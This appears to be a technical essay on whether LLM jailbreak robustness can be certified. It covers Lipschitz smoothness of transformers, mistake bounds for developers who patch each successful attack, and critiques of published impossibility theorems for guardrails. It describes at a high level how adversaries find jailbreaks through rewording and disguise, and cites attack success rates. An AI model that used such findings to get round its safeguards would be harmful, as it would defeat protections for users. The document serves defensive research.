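The last row corresponds to a prompt of 20 tokens in the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that represents each token by 768 numbers. There are fewer than 10^100 strings of that length, so testing them all would take far less work than testing the grid.

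The grid could be much smaller if the harmful prompts occupied only a thin part of the space. In *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, Benning (2025) explains that the number of centres depends on the dimension of the set being covered, which can be lower than that of the surrounding space. If all harmful prompts lay on a smooth six-dimensional surface, the number of centres would grow with precision as it does for a six-dimensional cube. A million centres would be feasible, but the developer can only estimate $f_n(c)$ by sampling, so each centre needs many answers. To be 95% confident that all million failure probabilities are below 5%, the developer would have to sample 328 answers at each centre and find them all harmless.

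*Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* (Nesterov, 2012) shows that choosing each test in light of earlier results doesn't reduce the number of tests needed in the worst case. Suppose every test so far has found a failure probability of zero. If the cube is divided into 5^d cells with sides of length 0.2, then after fewer than 5^d tests, at least one cell has no test inside it. A failure probability that rises from 0 at the edge of that cell to 0.1 at its centre is consistent with L = 1 and with all the results, so the tester can't tell this model from one that never fails. In 100 dimensions, 5^d is about 8 × 10^69.

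*Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) gives a similar lower bound. Benning extends the result to spaces of other shapes, where the best possible method needs at most one fewer test than an optimal set of centres. A limit on how quickly the slope of $f_n$ can change would roughly halve the exponent, but the number of tests would still grow exponentially with the dimension.

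Benning regards such worst cases as a poor guide to ordinary optimisation, which works well in practice, and studies randomly chosen functions instead. In a typical function, the results at some points give hints about where the highest values are. This is a good reason to expect that a search for jailbreaks will often succeed with far fewer than 5^d tests. It is much less helpful for showing that no jailbreak exists, because an unsuccessful search may have missed a small region that gave no hints.

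### Are real models smooth enough?

The main obstacle to a finite Lipschitz constant for transformers is self-attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard self-attention has no finite constant if inputs can be arbitrarily large. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), self-attention has finite local constants, which grow with the size of the input vectors and the length of the sequence. The vectors of a finite vocabulary have a maximum size, so self-attention has a finite constant for prompts of limited length.

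The constant may still be very large. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that for bounded inputs, the local constant of self-attention grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. In measurements on BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, it grew roughly as the fourth root on ordinary text, but reached the square-root rate on inputs built to be difficult. Going from 100 tokens to a million would multiply the constant by about 10 at the slower rate and 100 at the faster one. Self-attention is only one operation in a transformer. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) obtains a constant for a whole conventional transformer by multiplying the constants of its layers. If a model had 32 layers with a constant of 10 each, the product would be 10^32.

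Developers could instead train models to be smooth. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) does this for a small, 145-million-parameter language model. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. It matched the unconstrained model only when the bound rose to 10^264. If $f_n$ had a constant that large, a grid for ε = 0.1 would need 10^265 centres along each dimension.

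The true constant of that model could be far smaller than 10^264, because the bound multiplies worst cases across layers and the model operated far from those worst cases. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, while the unconstrained model reached 148,480. On an easier task, a small image classifier with a bound of 15.2 was as accurate as one with a bound of 7,618.8 and more robust to altered images. Smoothness is therefore a plausible goal for training, but a certificate needs a proven constant, and those proven for competitive language models are too large to be useful.

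Measurements of typical behaviour look much better. In *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026), researchers slightly changed the embeddings of 100 mathematics, coding and science prompts. In 95% of cases, the estimated value of the model's continuations changed by at most about 1.5 times as much as its next-token probabilities did. However, a Lipschitz constant must also hold in the other 5%, and none of these tests involved refusals. More generally, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a uniform limit on sensitivity guarantees robustness, but high measured robustness guarantees only low average sensitivity.

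Refusals can be very sensitive to small changes in the input. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tests a base model, which has had no refusal training, by supplying the first word of its answers. Changing only the punctuation and whitespace around that word raised the rate of harmful answers to unsafe requests from 0.2% to 42.4%. The failure probability therefore rose by at least 42 percentage points for at least one request. With L = 1, the two versions of that input would have to be at least 0.42 apart, more than eight times the distance that one centre covers at ε = 0.1. For inputs this similar to count as close together, L must be much larger than 1.

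Models with refusal training show the same problem. If L = 1, the rewording with a 28% failure probability in Angell and colleagues' test would have to be at a distance of about 0.28 or more from the original request. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-4-series models can look robust on single prompts but refuse unreliably after minimal rephrasing. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares the standard wording of each harmful request with four rewordings that keep its meaning, and finds that testing only the standard wording underestimates how much a model's safety depends on phrasing.

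Prompts with the same meaning may not be close together inside the model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put the same questions into 12 different templates and followed the internal representations through the layers of open models with up to 4 billion parameters. Differently worded versions of a question moved apart. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between them grew from nearly 0 to about 70. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same kind moved closer together over most of the network. When Liu and Chu forced the prompts' representations to coincide at one layer, the language models' outputs became more alike, which suggests that the distance is a cause of the sensitivity to wording.

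We could choose a distance that suits the model, such as the difference between two prompts' failure probabilities on the version under test. Then L = 1 by definition, and at ε = 0.1 ten centres or fewer are enough. But to find which centre a new prompt is close to, we would have to measure its failure probability, which the grid was meant to make unnecessary. We could instead count the tokens in which two prompts differ. This distance is easy to compute, and L = 1 works for every model, because different prompts are at least 1 apart and probabilities never differ by more than 1. But no two different prompts are then within 0.05 of each other, so the grid has to include every prompt, which again means 10^100 tests for strings of 20 tokens.

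## How many rounds a defender needs when every successful attack is used for training

A developer who trains on each successful attack may need far fewer rounds than there are prompts, because one attack can reveal how to treat many others. Learning theorists have studied this since the 1980s as a game between a learner and an adversary. For some sets of possible rules, they can calculate the largest number of mistakes the best learner will make, even if the adversary chooses every prompt. That would give the developer a limit on rounds that is known in advance, which Egorov's and Dini's theorems do not provide.

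### The patching game

Let a rule be any division of all prompts, harmless ones included, into those to refuse and those to answer. The game starts with a class H of rules that could be correct. Each round has three steps:

1. The developer releases a version, which follows some rule.
2. The attacker shows a prompt that the version gets wrong. It is either a harmful prompt that the version answers or a harmless one that it refuses.
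3. The developer learns the right response to that prompt and updates the version.

The tolerance is fixed, so every version either refuses a given prompt or answers it. The attacker does not have to choose a correct rule in advance, but after each round at least one rule in H must agree with all the right responses revealed so far. Any limit on mistakes that holds against this attacker also holds when the correct rule is fixed from the start.

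*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly different order, in which the adversary names a prompt, the learner predicts the response, and the adversary reveals the correct one. Ashkezari (2026) notes in *Robust Online Learning* that the two orders are equivalent if the adversary knows how the learner would respond to every prompt.

Suppose the developer can guarantee at most d mistakes, and the attacker finds a mistake whenever there is one. Then after at most d rounds the model responds correctly to every prompt, so the worst-case failure is below the tolerance. This is uniform convergence at that tolerance, and the developer knows the maximum number of rounds in advance.

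### Littlestone trees

Suppose every prompt has a hazard level from 1 to 4, and the correct rule refuses everything at or above some level t, which is also 1, 2, 3 or 4. The developer doesn't know t. An attacker can plan two rounds with this tree:

```
                    level 2
            refuse /       \ answer
              level 1     level 3
      refuse /   \ answer   refuse /   \ answer
          t = 1   t = 2        t = 3   t = 4
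```

The attacker starts with a prompt at level 2. If the version answers, the attacker reveals that it should have refused, and moves to level 1. If the version refuses, the attacker reveals that it should have answered, and moves to level 3. The attacker then does the same at the new level, so the developer makes two mistakes before only one value of t is left.

This is a Littlestone tree. Each branching point is a prompt, and the two branches below it are the two possible responses. Every path from the top must have the same number of prompts, and some rule in the class must give all the responses along that path. The number of prompts on a path is the tree's depth, here 2. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of its deepest Littlestone tree.

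The four rules in this example have no tree of depth 3. Such a tree would need eight different rules, one for each path, because any two paths separate at a prompt to which their rules respond differently. By the same argument, a class of K rules has a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂ K.

The dimension can also be much lower. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the example of an infinite class in which each rule singles out one point. If exactly one prompt were harmful and the developer didn't know which, the dimension would be 1. A version that answers everything would make one mistake, on the harmful prompt, after which the developer would know the whole rule.

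### Littlestone's mistake bound

Littlestone proved in 1988 that a learner can guarantee at most d mistakes exactly when the class has no Littlestone tree of depth d + 1. If the class has such a tree, an attacker can force d + 1 mistakes by following it down.

If there is no such tree, Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm stays within the bound. It keeps the set of all rules that agree with every correct response revealed so far. For each prompt x, it splits this set into the rules that refuse x and those that answer x, and chooses the response of the part with the higher Littlestone dimension.

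If the choice is wrong, only the rules in the other part remain. The two parts cannot both have the same dimension as the whole set, because joining their deepest trees under x would produce a tree one level deeper. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. After d mistakes the dimension is 0, so only one rule is left.

This gives a rough ceiling for a real model. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, which have at most 2^128,000,000,000 possible settings, so the class of rules the model can follow has a Littlestone dimension of at most 128 billion. That bound is far smaller than the number of possible 20-token prompts, 10^100, and it doesn't depend on prompt length. But making 128 billion mistakes at one per second would take about 4,000 years. The true dimension may be much lower, but nobody could run the Standard Optimal Algorithm on a set of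 rules this large.

### Finitely many mistakes, with or without a limit

Bousquet and colleagues also study a weaker guarantee, under which the learner makes only finitely many mistakes but cannot say in advance how many. Let S be a sequence of prompts with their right responses, and M(S) the number of mistakes that the learner makes on it. The two guarantees are

$$\text{uniform:}\quad \exists d \;\; \forall S : \; M(S) \le d$$

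$$\text{universal:}\quad \forall S \;\; \exists d : \; M(S) \le d$$

They differ in the order of "∃d" and "∀S", just as uniform and pointwise convergence differ in the order of "∃N" and "∀x".

Bousquet and colleagues prove that if the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, some learner makes only finitely many mistakes against every adversary. Otherwise, an adversary can force any learner to make a mistake in every round. A class can have trees of every finite depth without having an infinite one. In that case, the universal guarantee of finitely many mistakes is possible, but a uniform bound on their number across all adversaries is not.

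The rule "refuse everything at or above hazard level t" can illustrate all three cases:

| Possible hazard levels | Littlestone trees | Mistakes by the best learner |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from 1 to M | None deeper than log₂ M | At most log₂ M |
| All whole numbers from 1 up | Every finite depth, but no infinite tree | Always finite, with no limit in advance |
| Real numbers between 0 and 1 | An infinite tree | One in every round |

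When hazard levels can be any whole number, the developer can begin by answering every prompt. If the first successful attack has level 1,000, then t is at most 1,000, and the developer can limit the remaining mistakes to nine. If it has level 1,000,000, the limit is 19 more. The developer can therefore state a limit only after the first mistake, because the attacker can start at any level, however high.

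Bousquet and colleagues describe this by extending the Littlestone dimension to ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. This class has dimension ω, the first infinite ordinal. If the scale also included all negative whole numbers, the dimension would be ω + 1, and the developer might not know the limit until the second mistake.

A developer who starts cautiously would lose the guarantee. Suppose the developer first refuses everything and then allows only the levels that turn out to be harmless. An attacker can reveal that level 1 is harmless, then level 2, then level 3, and so on. Each time, the current version has made another mistake, and a larger value of t is still possible. If t is fixed in advance, this developer makes at most t − 1 mistakes, all of them over-refusals.

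With real numbers, the attacker first shows a prompt at level 0.5. Whatever the version does, the attacker reveals that the other response was right, which places t in either the upper or the lower half of the scale. The attacker then shows a prompt at the middle of that half and repeats the process. An interval always remains to divide, so the developer makes a mistake in every round. The attacker only needs levels such as 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8, so an infinite list of finite prompts would be enough.

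After 20 such mistakes, the interval containing t covers less than a millionth of the scale, and ordinary users will rarely send a prompt in it. Bousquet and colleagues prove that if training examples and test prompts come at random from the same source, a learner can reduce its average error on this class in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. So an attacker can succeed in every round of the patching game even though the developer could push the average failure rate as close to zero as they like.

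The average error can fall exponentially with the number of examples if the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Zhang, 2023) extends this criterion to problems with more than two labels, such as refusal, partial compliance and full compliance.

An attacker may be unable to set the hazard level so precisely. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) defines a version of the Littlestone dimension for adversaries with limited precision, which can give guarantees even when the ordinary dimension is infinite. If attackers could only produce prompts at levels 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, the developer could learn the right response at all of these levels after at most nine mistakes.

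### Halving against patching one level at a time

The number of mistakes also depends on how far the developer generalises from each one. Suppose there are 1,000,000 hazard levels and t can be any of them. A developer who uses halving refuses a prompt when most of the rules that are still possible require it, so the first version refuses everything above level 500,000. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so 19 mistakes are enough to identify t.

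Now suppose the developer fixes only what the attacker has shown to be harmful. The first version refuses only level 1,000,000, which is harmful whatever t is. The attacker uses a prompt at level 999,999, and the next version refuses that level too. Then the attacker uses level 999,998, and so on. If t = 1, the attacker succeeds 999,999 times.

This second developer never refuses a harmless prompt, and no faster method can guarantee that. When the lowest level known to be harmful is 999,998, a version that also refuses level 999,997 risks over-refusal. The 19 mistakes of the halving method may include many over-refusals, and the developer must hear about them. If t is 900,000, the halving method's first version wrongly refuses 399,999 levels, from 500,001 to 899,999, and gives no harmful answers. If users report only harmful answers, the developer will never correct these refusals.

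A log of successful jailbreaks is therefore not enough for halving. Sangfor's system trains its guardrail on equal numbers of harmful and harmless samples, which provides some of the missing information. Fine-tuning a language model (continuing its training on new examples) doesn't exactly follow either method, and we need experiments on repeated adversarial training to show how far each fix generalizes.

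### When the attacker can disguise any request

A developer may know that a request is harmful without knowing all the ways to disguise it. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner in this position, which has correctly labelled examples and an attack finder but no description of the possible disguises. Given a version of the model and an example, a perfect attack finder either returns a disguise of the example that the version gets wrong or confirms that there is none.

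Their CycleRobust algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a learner that has a mistake bound, such as the Standard Optimal Algorithm.
2. Take the training examples in turn and run the attack finder on each one with the current version.
3. Whenever the attack finder returns a disguise that works, give it the label of the original example and update the version.
4. Repeat the whole pass until one pass finds no successful disguise.

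Each update corrects a mistake, so the Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most lit(H) updates, where lit(H) is the Littlestone dimension of the class. Training takes at most lit(H) + 1 passes over the examples. With 10,000 examples and a dimension of 19, that is at most 20 passes, or 200,000 runs of the attack finder. The final version withstands every possible disguise of every training example.

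The algorithm also gives a guarantee for new requests that come from the same source as the training examples. Given enough examples, roughly in proportion to lit(H), there is a high probability that only a small share of new requests have any disguise that gets through. This is much stronger than a low failure rate on a fixed list of disguised prompts, because it covers the worst disguise of each request. But it is still an average over requests, so a rare request could still get through in every disguise.

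A real attacker may miss some disguises that would work. Montasser and colleagues therefore also analyse a learner that faces an attacker of any strength and updates after each successful attack. They prove that the Standard Optimal Algorithm is successfully attacked at most lit(H) times, no matter which disguises the attacker uses or how often it changes its method. These attacks may be spread over any length of time, so a year without a successful attack doesn't show that there will be no more.

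For a lower bound, they use the threshold dimension, written Tdim(H). This is the largest k for which there are k prompts and k rules in H such that the first rule refuses only the first prompt, the second refuses only the first two, and so on. For every class, there is a source of requests such that, against any learner, some attacker with a suitable set of disguises succeeds at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\bigl(\mathrm{Tdim}(H) - 1\bigr)$$

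times. The proof constructs many possible sets of disguises from these rules and picks one at random. The learner has to work out which set the attacker is using, and it cannot do so from undisguised requests. Even perfect knowledge of what ordinary users send would not remove the lower bound.

For the million hazard levels, the threshold dimension is 1,000,000, so the lower bound is about 10 successful attacks and the upper bound is 19. In general the gap may be much wider. Montasser and colleagues use the fact that Tdim(H) is at least log₂ lit(H), rounded down, so if all we know about a class is that its Littlestone dimension is 1,000,000, the upper bound is a million successful attacks and the lower bound is only about two.

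Ashkezari found the exact optimal mistake bound for a related game in which the learner knows which disguises are possible. In each round the learner responds to a disguised input, then finds out the original input and the right response. The bound is the depth of the deepest tree of a modified kind, in which each branching point is a pair of inputs that the attacker can disguise as the same text. The learner has to decide which of the two was disguised. Without disguises, this depth is the ordinary Littlestone dimension.

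Ashkezari proves that (L + 1) log₂ G mistakes are enough when the learner knows only that the correct list of disguises is one of G candidate lists. Here L is the modified dimension for the correct list. With L = 19 and 1,000 candidates, that is about 200 mistakes. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who invents a disguise that is on none of the lists.

### When developers find attacks by chance

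Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, replace the perfect attack finder with a process that finds attacks at random. Suppose there are N possible attacks. In every round, each unfixed attack has a probability of at least p of coming to light, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The developer fixes everything found before the next round, and all fixes last. The probability that any attack is still unfixed after n rounds is then at most N(1 − p)ⁿ. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that all attacks are fixed, it is enough to complete

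$$n \ge \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{p}$$

rounds. With a million attacks and p = 1%, the developer can be 99% sure of having fixed them all after 1,843 rounds. With a trillion attacks, 3,224 rounds are enough. One round may find thousands of attacks in this model, which is why the number of rounds grows so slowly.

Such a high p is hard to achieve for every attack. If testers try one of the million attacks at random each round, p is one in a million and the expected number of rounds is about 14.4 million. Broader fixes would greatly reduce this number. If the attacks form 500 families of equal size, and finding any member leads to a fix for its whole family, the expected number of rounds is about 3,400.

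The chance of discovering an attack may decline over time, for instance because testers turn to newer attacks. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the attack will still be fixed eventually, with probability 1, if the chances in successive rounds add up to infinity. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability that the attack survives n rounds is 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0. But if the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and there is a 50% probability that nobody ever finds the attack. A developer who wants to claim even pointwise convergence must therefore show that the chance of finding each attack doesn't shrink too quickly.

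If longer and longer contexts keep making new attacks possible, Majumdar and Chavan can guarantee only that the developer eventually fixes each attack. There may never be a time when all of them are fixed, as with growing disguise.

### What fine-tuning may not satisfy

These bounds apply to idealised learners, and fine-tuning may violate several of their assumptions.

The first is that the class contains a correct rule. A larger class is more likely to contain one, but it may also have a higher Littlestone dimension. If no rule in the class is right about every prompt, the learner may never stop making mistakes. Ashkezari compares the learner with the best single rule in the class. Over T rounds, the expected number of mistakes the learner makes beyond that rule's grows roughly as √T in the worst case. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million would multiply these extra mistakes by about ten,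 though there would be fewer per round. Mistakes can also continue after the developer changes its policy, because no single rule may then fit both the old and new reports.

The bounds also require the learner never to forget a correction. Halving permanently discards every rule that contradicts an earlier report, but fine-tuning changes parameters that also affect responses to earlier prompts. If training on prompt A undid the fix for prompt B, and training on B undid the fix for A, an attacker could alternate between the two prompts and succeed forever. Majumdar and Chavan point out that keeping an old attack in a test database doesn't preserve the fix.

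Reports must also have the right labels. With halving, one false report can permanently eliminate the correct rule. Suppose t is 900,000 and someone wrongly labels a prompt at level 600,000 as harmful. The developer then discards every value of t above 600,000, and later correct reports will contradict the false one. Automated judges and the language models that write training samples can introduce such errors, and people may disagree about borderline requests.

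CycleRobust needs a perfect attack finder, which Montasser and colleagues say is generally intractable to build. With an imperfect one, they can still guarantee a low failure rate against that same attack finder, provided that its method doesn't change and that some rule in the class withstands it. The procedure keeps the version that has survived enough attacks in a row. A different attacker may still break that version easily, so surviving an internal red team (a group that tries to break the model before release) doesn't guarantee a low failure rate against the public.

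The number lit(H) applies to the Standard Optimal Algorithm. A learner that generalises less from each mistake may need many more rounds, as the difference between 19 and 999,999 shows. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues knew of no formal guarantee that ordinary adversarial training of neural networks would protect against future attacks, even attacks that use the same method as the training.

### When a finite number of failures is acceptable

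Suppose all these assumptions hold and the developer can guarantee at most 19 mistakes. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm each mistake does. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, separates low-stakes situations from the problem of handling catastrophes. In *low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and care instead about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

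In a low-stakes situation, the developer doesn't have to anticipate every difficult prompt. When users start sending new kinds of prompts, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining will correct it before the total losses become large. For example, if a chatbot sometimes reproduces a few lines of copyrighted text, nineteen such answers before the developer learns the right rule would probably be tolerable.

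Christiano makes this precise with three quantities: ρ, the most that a single decision can cost; k, the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from the latest data; and T, the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to be at most about

$$\rho \, k \, \sqrt{T}$$

Suppose ρ is 1 and k is 1,000. After a million decisions, the permitted loss is about a million, or 1 per decision, which is no better than getting every decision wrong. After 10 billion decisions, it is about 100 million, or 0.01 per decision. The guarantee is useful only if the system runs long enough and the damage it can do before retraining, ρk, is small compared with the total value at stake.

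This bound has been proved for convex losses, where training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly and considered the experiments known at the time broadly consistent with that view. Christiano also warns that a situation can be unsafe overall even when each decision has low stakes. Things could get worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand, and retraining doesn't help if nobody recognises the mistakes.

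Faster fixes reduce harm that builds up over time. In Majumdar and Chavan's model of a race between attacker and defender, the defender's loss is proportional to how long an exploit remains usable. If the defender finds weaknesses three times as fast as the attacker, the attacker finds a weakness first 25% of the time. Cutting the average repair time from ten days to one then reduces the expected exposure from 2.5 days to 0.25 days, but the chance of a successful attack stays at 25% if the attacker keeps searching as hard as before. Faster repair also gives the attacker less reason to search, and if discovery and repair are both fast enough, the attacker does best not to search.

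Repair does much less good if a single answer causes the harm. If a model gives someone a workable plan for a biological weapon, training the next version to refuse the same prompt doesn't take the plan back. Majumdar and Chavan similarly point out that when the developer learns of an attack from a real incident, the fix can prevent a recurrence, but the guarantee of eventual protection doesn't cover the original harm. With stakes this high, even a guarantee of at most one mistake may be too weak.

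The developer can try to trigger all the model's mistakes before release, when harmful answers reach only the testers. A mistake bound limits how many fixes the testers will ever need to supply. But if the bound is 19 and the testers stop finding mistakes after 12, up to seven more could still happen after release, and only a perfect attack finder could rule them out.

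## What the impossibility theorems prove and what they leave open

If worst-case robustness is impossible, counting rounds is pointless. To rule out uniform convergence, it would be enough to prove that there is some failure probability c above 0 that an attacker can reach on every version:

$$\exists c > 0 \;\; \forall n \;\; \exists x \in X : \; f_n(x) \ge c$$

The prompt x may differ from version to version, so pointwise convergence would still be possible, as growing disguise shows. But a model that refuses everything has $w_n = 0$ for every $n$, so a valid proof must assume something that rules out such a model, for instance that the model stays useful.

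### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a paper on the limits of guardrails in the peer-reviewed journal IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026. In a press release the following month, NIST quoted Vassilev as saying that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeated the claim to security professionals. Vassilev counts safety training among the guardrails, so the claim would apply to every version of a model.

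The paper models guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only valid proofs of true statements. Vassilev proves that for every checker there is a true statement for which it accepts no proof. This is Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem in a form Gregory Chaitin gave in 1974.

Chaitin's form concerns the lengths of programs. A very short program can output a million letters that repeat "ab", but most texts of that length can't be output by a program much shorter than the text. Let T(x, n) be the statement that every program that outputs the harmful prompt x is longer than n bits. For any n, T(x, n) is true for infinitely many harmful prompts x. Attackers can make infinitely many harmful prompts by adding harmless text to one, but only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt.

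The proof that the checker misses some of these truths has four steps:

1. Write a program that searches through all harmful prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt x for which the checker accepts a proof of T(x, n).
2. Only the number n varies in this program, and it takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits and n is 20,000, the total is about 10,015 bits.
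3. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would output x. But then T(x, n) would be false, although the checker had accepted a proof of it.
4. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search never succeeds. For this n, the checker accepts no proof of T(x, n) for any harmful prompt x.

Vassilev concludes from this that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. That does not follow, because T(x, n) is about the length of programs, not about harm. Suppose x is a request for help building a bomb, followed by a million random digits. Almost certainly no short program outputs x, and the checker cannot prove this. But a rule that refuses every prompt beginning with that request will block x, and applying the rule does not require knowing the length of the shortest program. Vassilev even takes x from a set defined as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and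 blocks".

The search in step 1 also has to pick out the harmful prompts. If a program of fixed length can do that, the developer could use it as a guardrail that blocks every harmful prompt and no harmless ones.

"Refuse every prompt" is a simple counterexample to the press release's claim, because it is a finite set of guardrails that no prompt gets past. The proof cannot exclude this rule, even though Vassilev could reply that such a system isn't aligned. The paper defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts as well as blocking undesirable ones, but the proof never uses the first requirement.

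### A follow-up, and a version that would work

The gap is easier to see in a follow-up that credits Vassilev as its inspiration. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, treats an input, an output and a policy as one string x. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, a sound formal system cannot prove the statement "x complies with the policy, and every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Hasan then claims, as a corollary, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity.

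The theorem doesn't imply the corollary, because the second half of the combined statement may be the only part that can't be proved. Suppose the policy allows a single output, a standard refusal. A verifier can certify every compliant case by comparing the output with that refusal, however complex the input is. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which also requires that such proofs exist. Even if the corollary were true, it would concern safe outputs that a verifier fails to certify. A developer who blocked every uncertified output would lose some harmless answers but release no harmful ones.

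A different argument shows that some policies are impossible to follow exactly. Suppose the policy is to refuse a prompt if it contains a computer program that eventually stops, and to answer it otherwise. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop, so any guardrail that always reaches a decision must get some prompt wrong. But the developer can choose which kind of mistake the guardrail makes. If it refuses every prompt containing a program, it gives no harmful answers, but it also refuses some prompts it should answer. Real policies are probably easier to apply than this one, since staff have to be able to judge individual prompts in a reasonable time.

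### The theorem for finite context windows

Vassilev also states the theorem for real models, whose context windows hold only finitely many prompts. In one of the proof's two cases, every harmful prompt that fits in the window has a program of at most n bits, so T(x, n) is false for all of them. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove these false statements as satisfying the theorem. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot prove, and no sound checker can prove a false one.

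In the other case, some harmful prompt has no program that short, and Vassilev repeats the search argument. This requires n to be larger than the search program, which must contain the checker. It also requires n to be smaller than the longest prompt, give or take a small constant, because a program can always output a text by storing a copy of it. At Vassilev's average of four characters per token, a prompt of a million tokens is about 32 million bits. If the checker were a guardrail model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, it would take up 16 billion bits, 500 times as much. Unless a far shorter program could generate those parameters, no value of n would meet both requirements.

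The argument can work for a small checker, such as a short list of rules, but its conclusion is only about program lengths. Vassilev also assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible harmful prompts. But one rule can cover any number of prompts, so this assumption doesn't imply that some prompts get past the guardrails. A table listing the right response to every prompt would also be a finite guardrail, though far too large to build.

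### NIST's advice

The press release recommends red teams that constantly look for new harmful prompts, continuous updates against the prompts they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev describes the goal as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't depend on the theorem. Developers already have reason to keep searching, because people keep finding jailbreaks in released models. Even a developer who had built a perfect guardrail would need to keep testing it until they could prove it was perfect.

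The theorem also would not show that the advice works. Even if every version had a working prompt, updates might or might not make that prompt harder to find. If one more layer of disguise is enough to defeat each update, finding the next prompt may take almost no effort. If each update instead left a single working prompt at a random place among 10^100 candidates, an attacker with no clues would have practically no chance of finding it. Vassilev argues that updates do make attackers' work harder, because the proof doesn't show how to construct attacks and a prompt that got past the old policy may fail against the new one. But the theorem doesn't establish how easily an attacker could find a replacement, so how much harder updates make the attacker's work has to be measured.

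### The defense trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a theorem about filters that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They give each prompt a score for how far the model's response departs from safe behaviour, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold. A filter could have three desirable properties:

- Continuity: the filter rewrites similar prompts in similar ways.
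- Usefulness: it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- Completeness: after filtering, every prompt is safe.

The theorem shows that no filter has all three properties if the score is continuous, the space of prompts is connected (roughly, all in one piece), and some prompts score below the threshold and others above it. It also requires that distinct points can be separated, a mild condition that ordinary spaces meet. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

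Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's score equals its position, and the threshold is 0.5. The filter leaves 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged because they are safe. These prompts approach 0.5, so a continuous filter must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the filter is incomplete.

The general proof has the same structure. The set of prompts that a continuous filter leaves unchanged is closed, so it contains every point that the safe prompts approach. In a connected space, the safe prompts must approach some point that isn't safe, because otherwise they would form a separate piece. By continuity, that point has a score exactly at the threshold, and the filter leaves it unchanged.

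This failure may be very mild. In the example, the filter could leave prompts up to 0.5 alone and replace every higher x with 1 − x, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1. No prompt would then be above the threshold, and only the prompt at 0.5 would be at it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign.

The filter can be complete if it over-refuses a little. Suppose it leaves prompts up to 0.4 unchanged and replaces every higher one with 0.4. The filter is continuous, and every prompt comes out well below the threshold. The only safe prompts it changes are those between 0.4 and 0.5. A filter that replaces every prompt with the same safe one is also continuous and complete, but useless.

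### When unsafe prompts survive the filter

Bhatt and colleagues also prove that prompts above the threshold can survive filtering if the score rises steeply enough. Let z be a threshold-level prompt that the filter leaves unchanged, and let K be the filter's Lipschitz constant. The filter can move a prompt at distance d from z by at most (K + 1)d. If the score changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance along the filter's moves, filtering can lower the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. Some prompts therefore stay unsafe if the score rises from z in some direction at a rate G with

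$$G > \ell\,(K+1)$$

For the open model Llama-3-8B and a hypothetical filter, the paper estimates G at about 5 and ℓ at about 1, and sets K to 1. A prompt at distance 0.02 from z could then score 0.10 above the threshold. The filter could remove at most 0.04 of that, so the prompt would still score at least 0.06 above the threshold.

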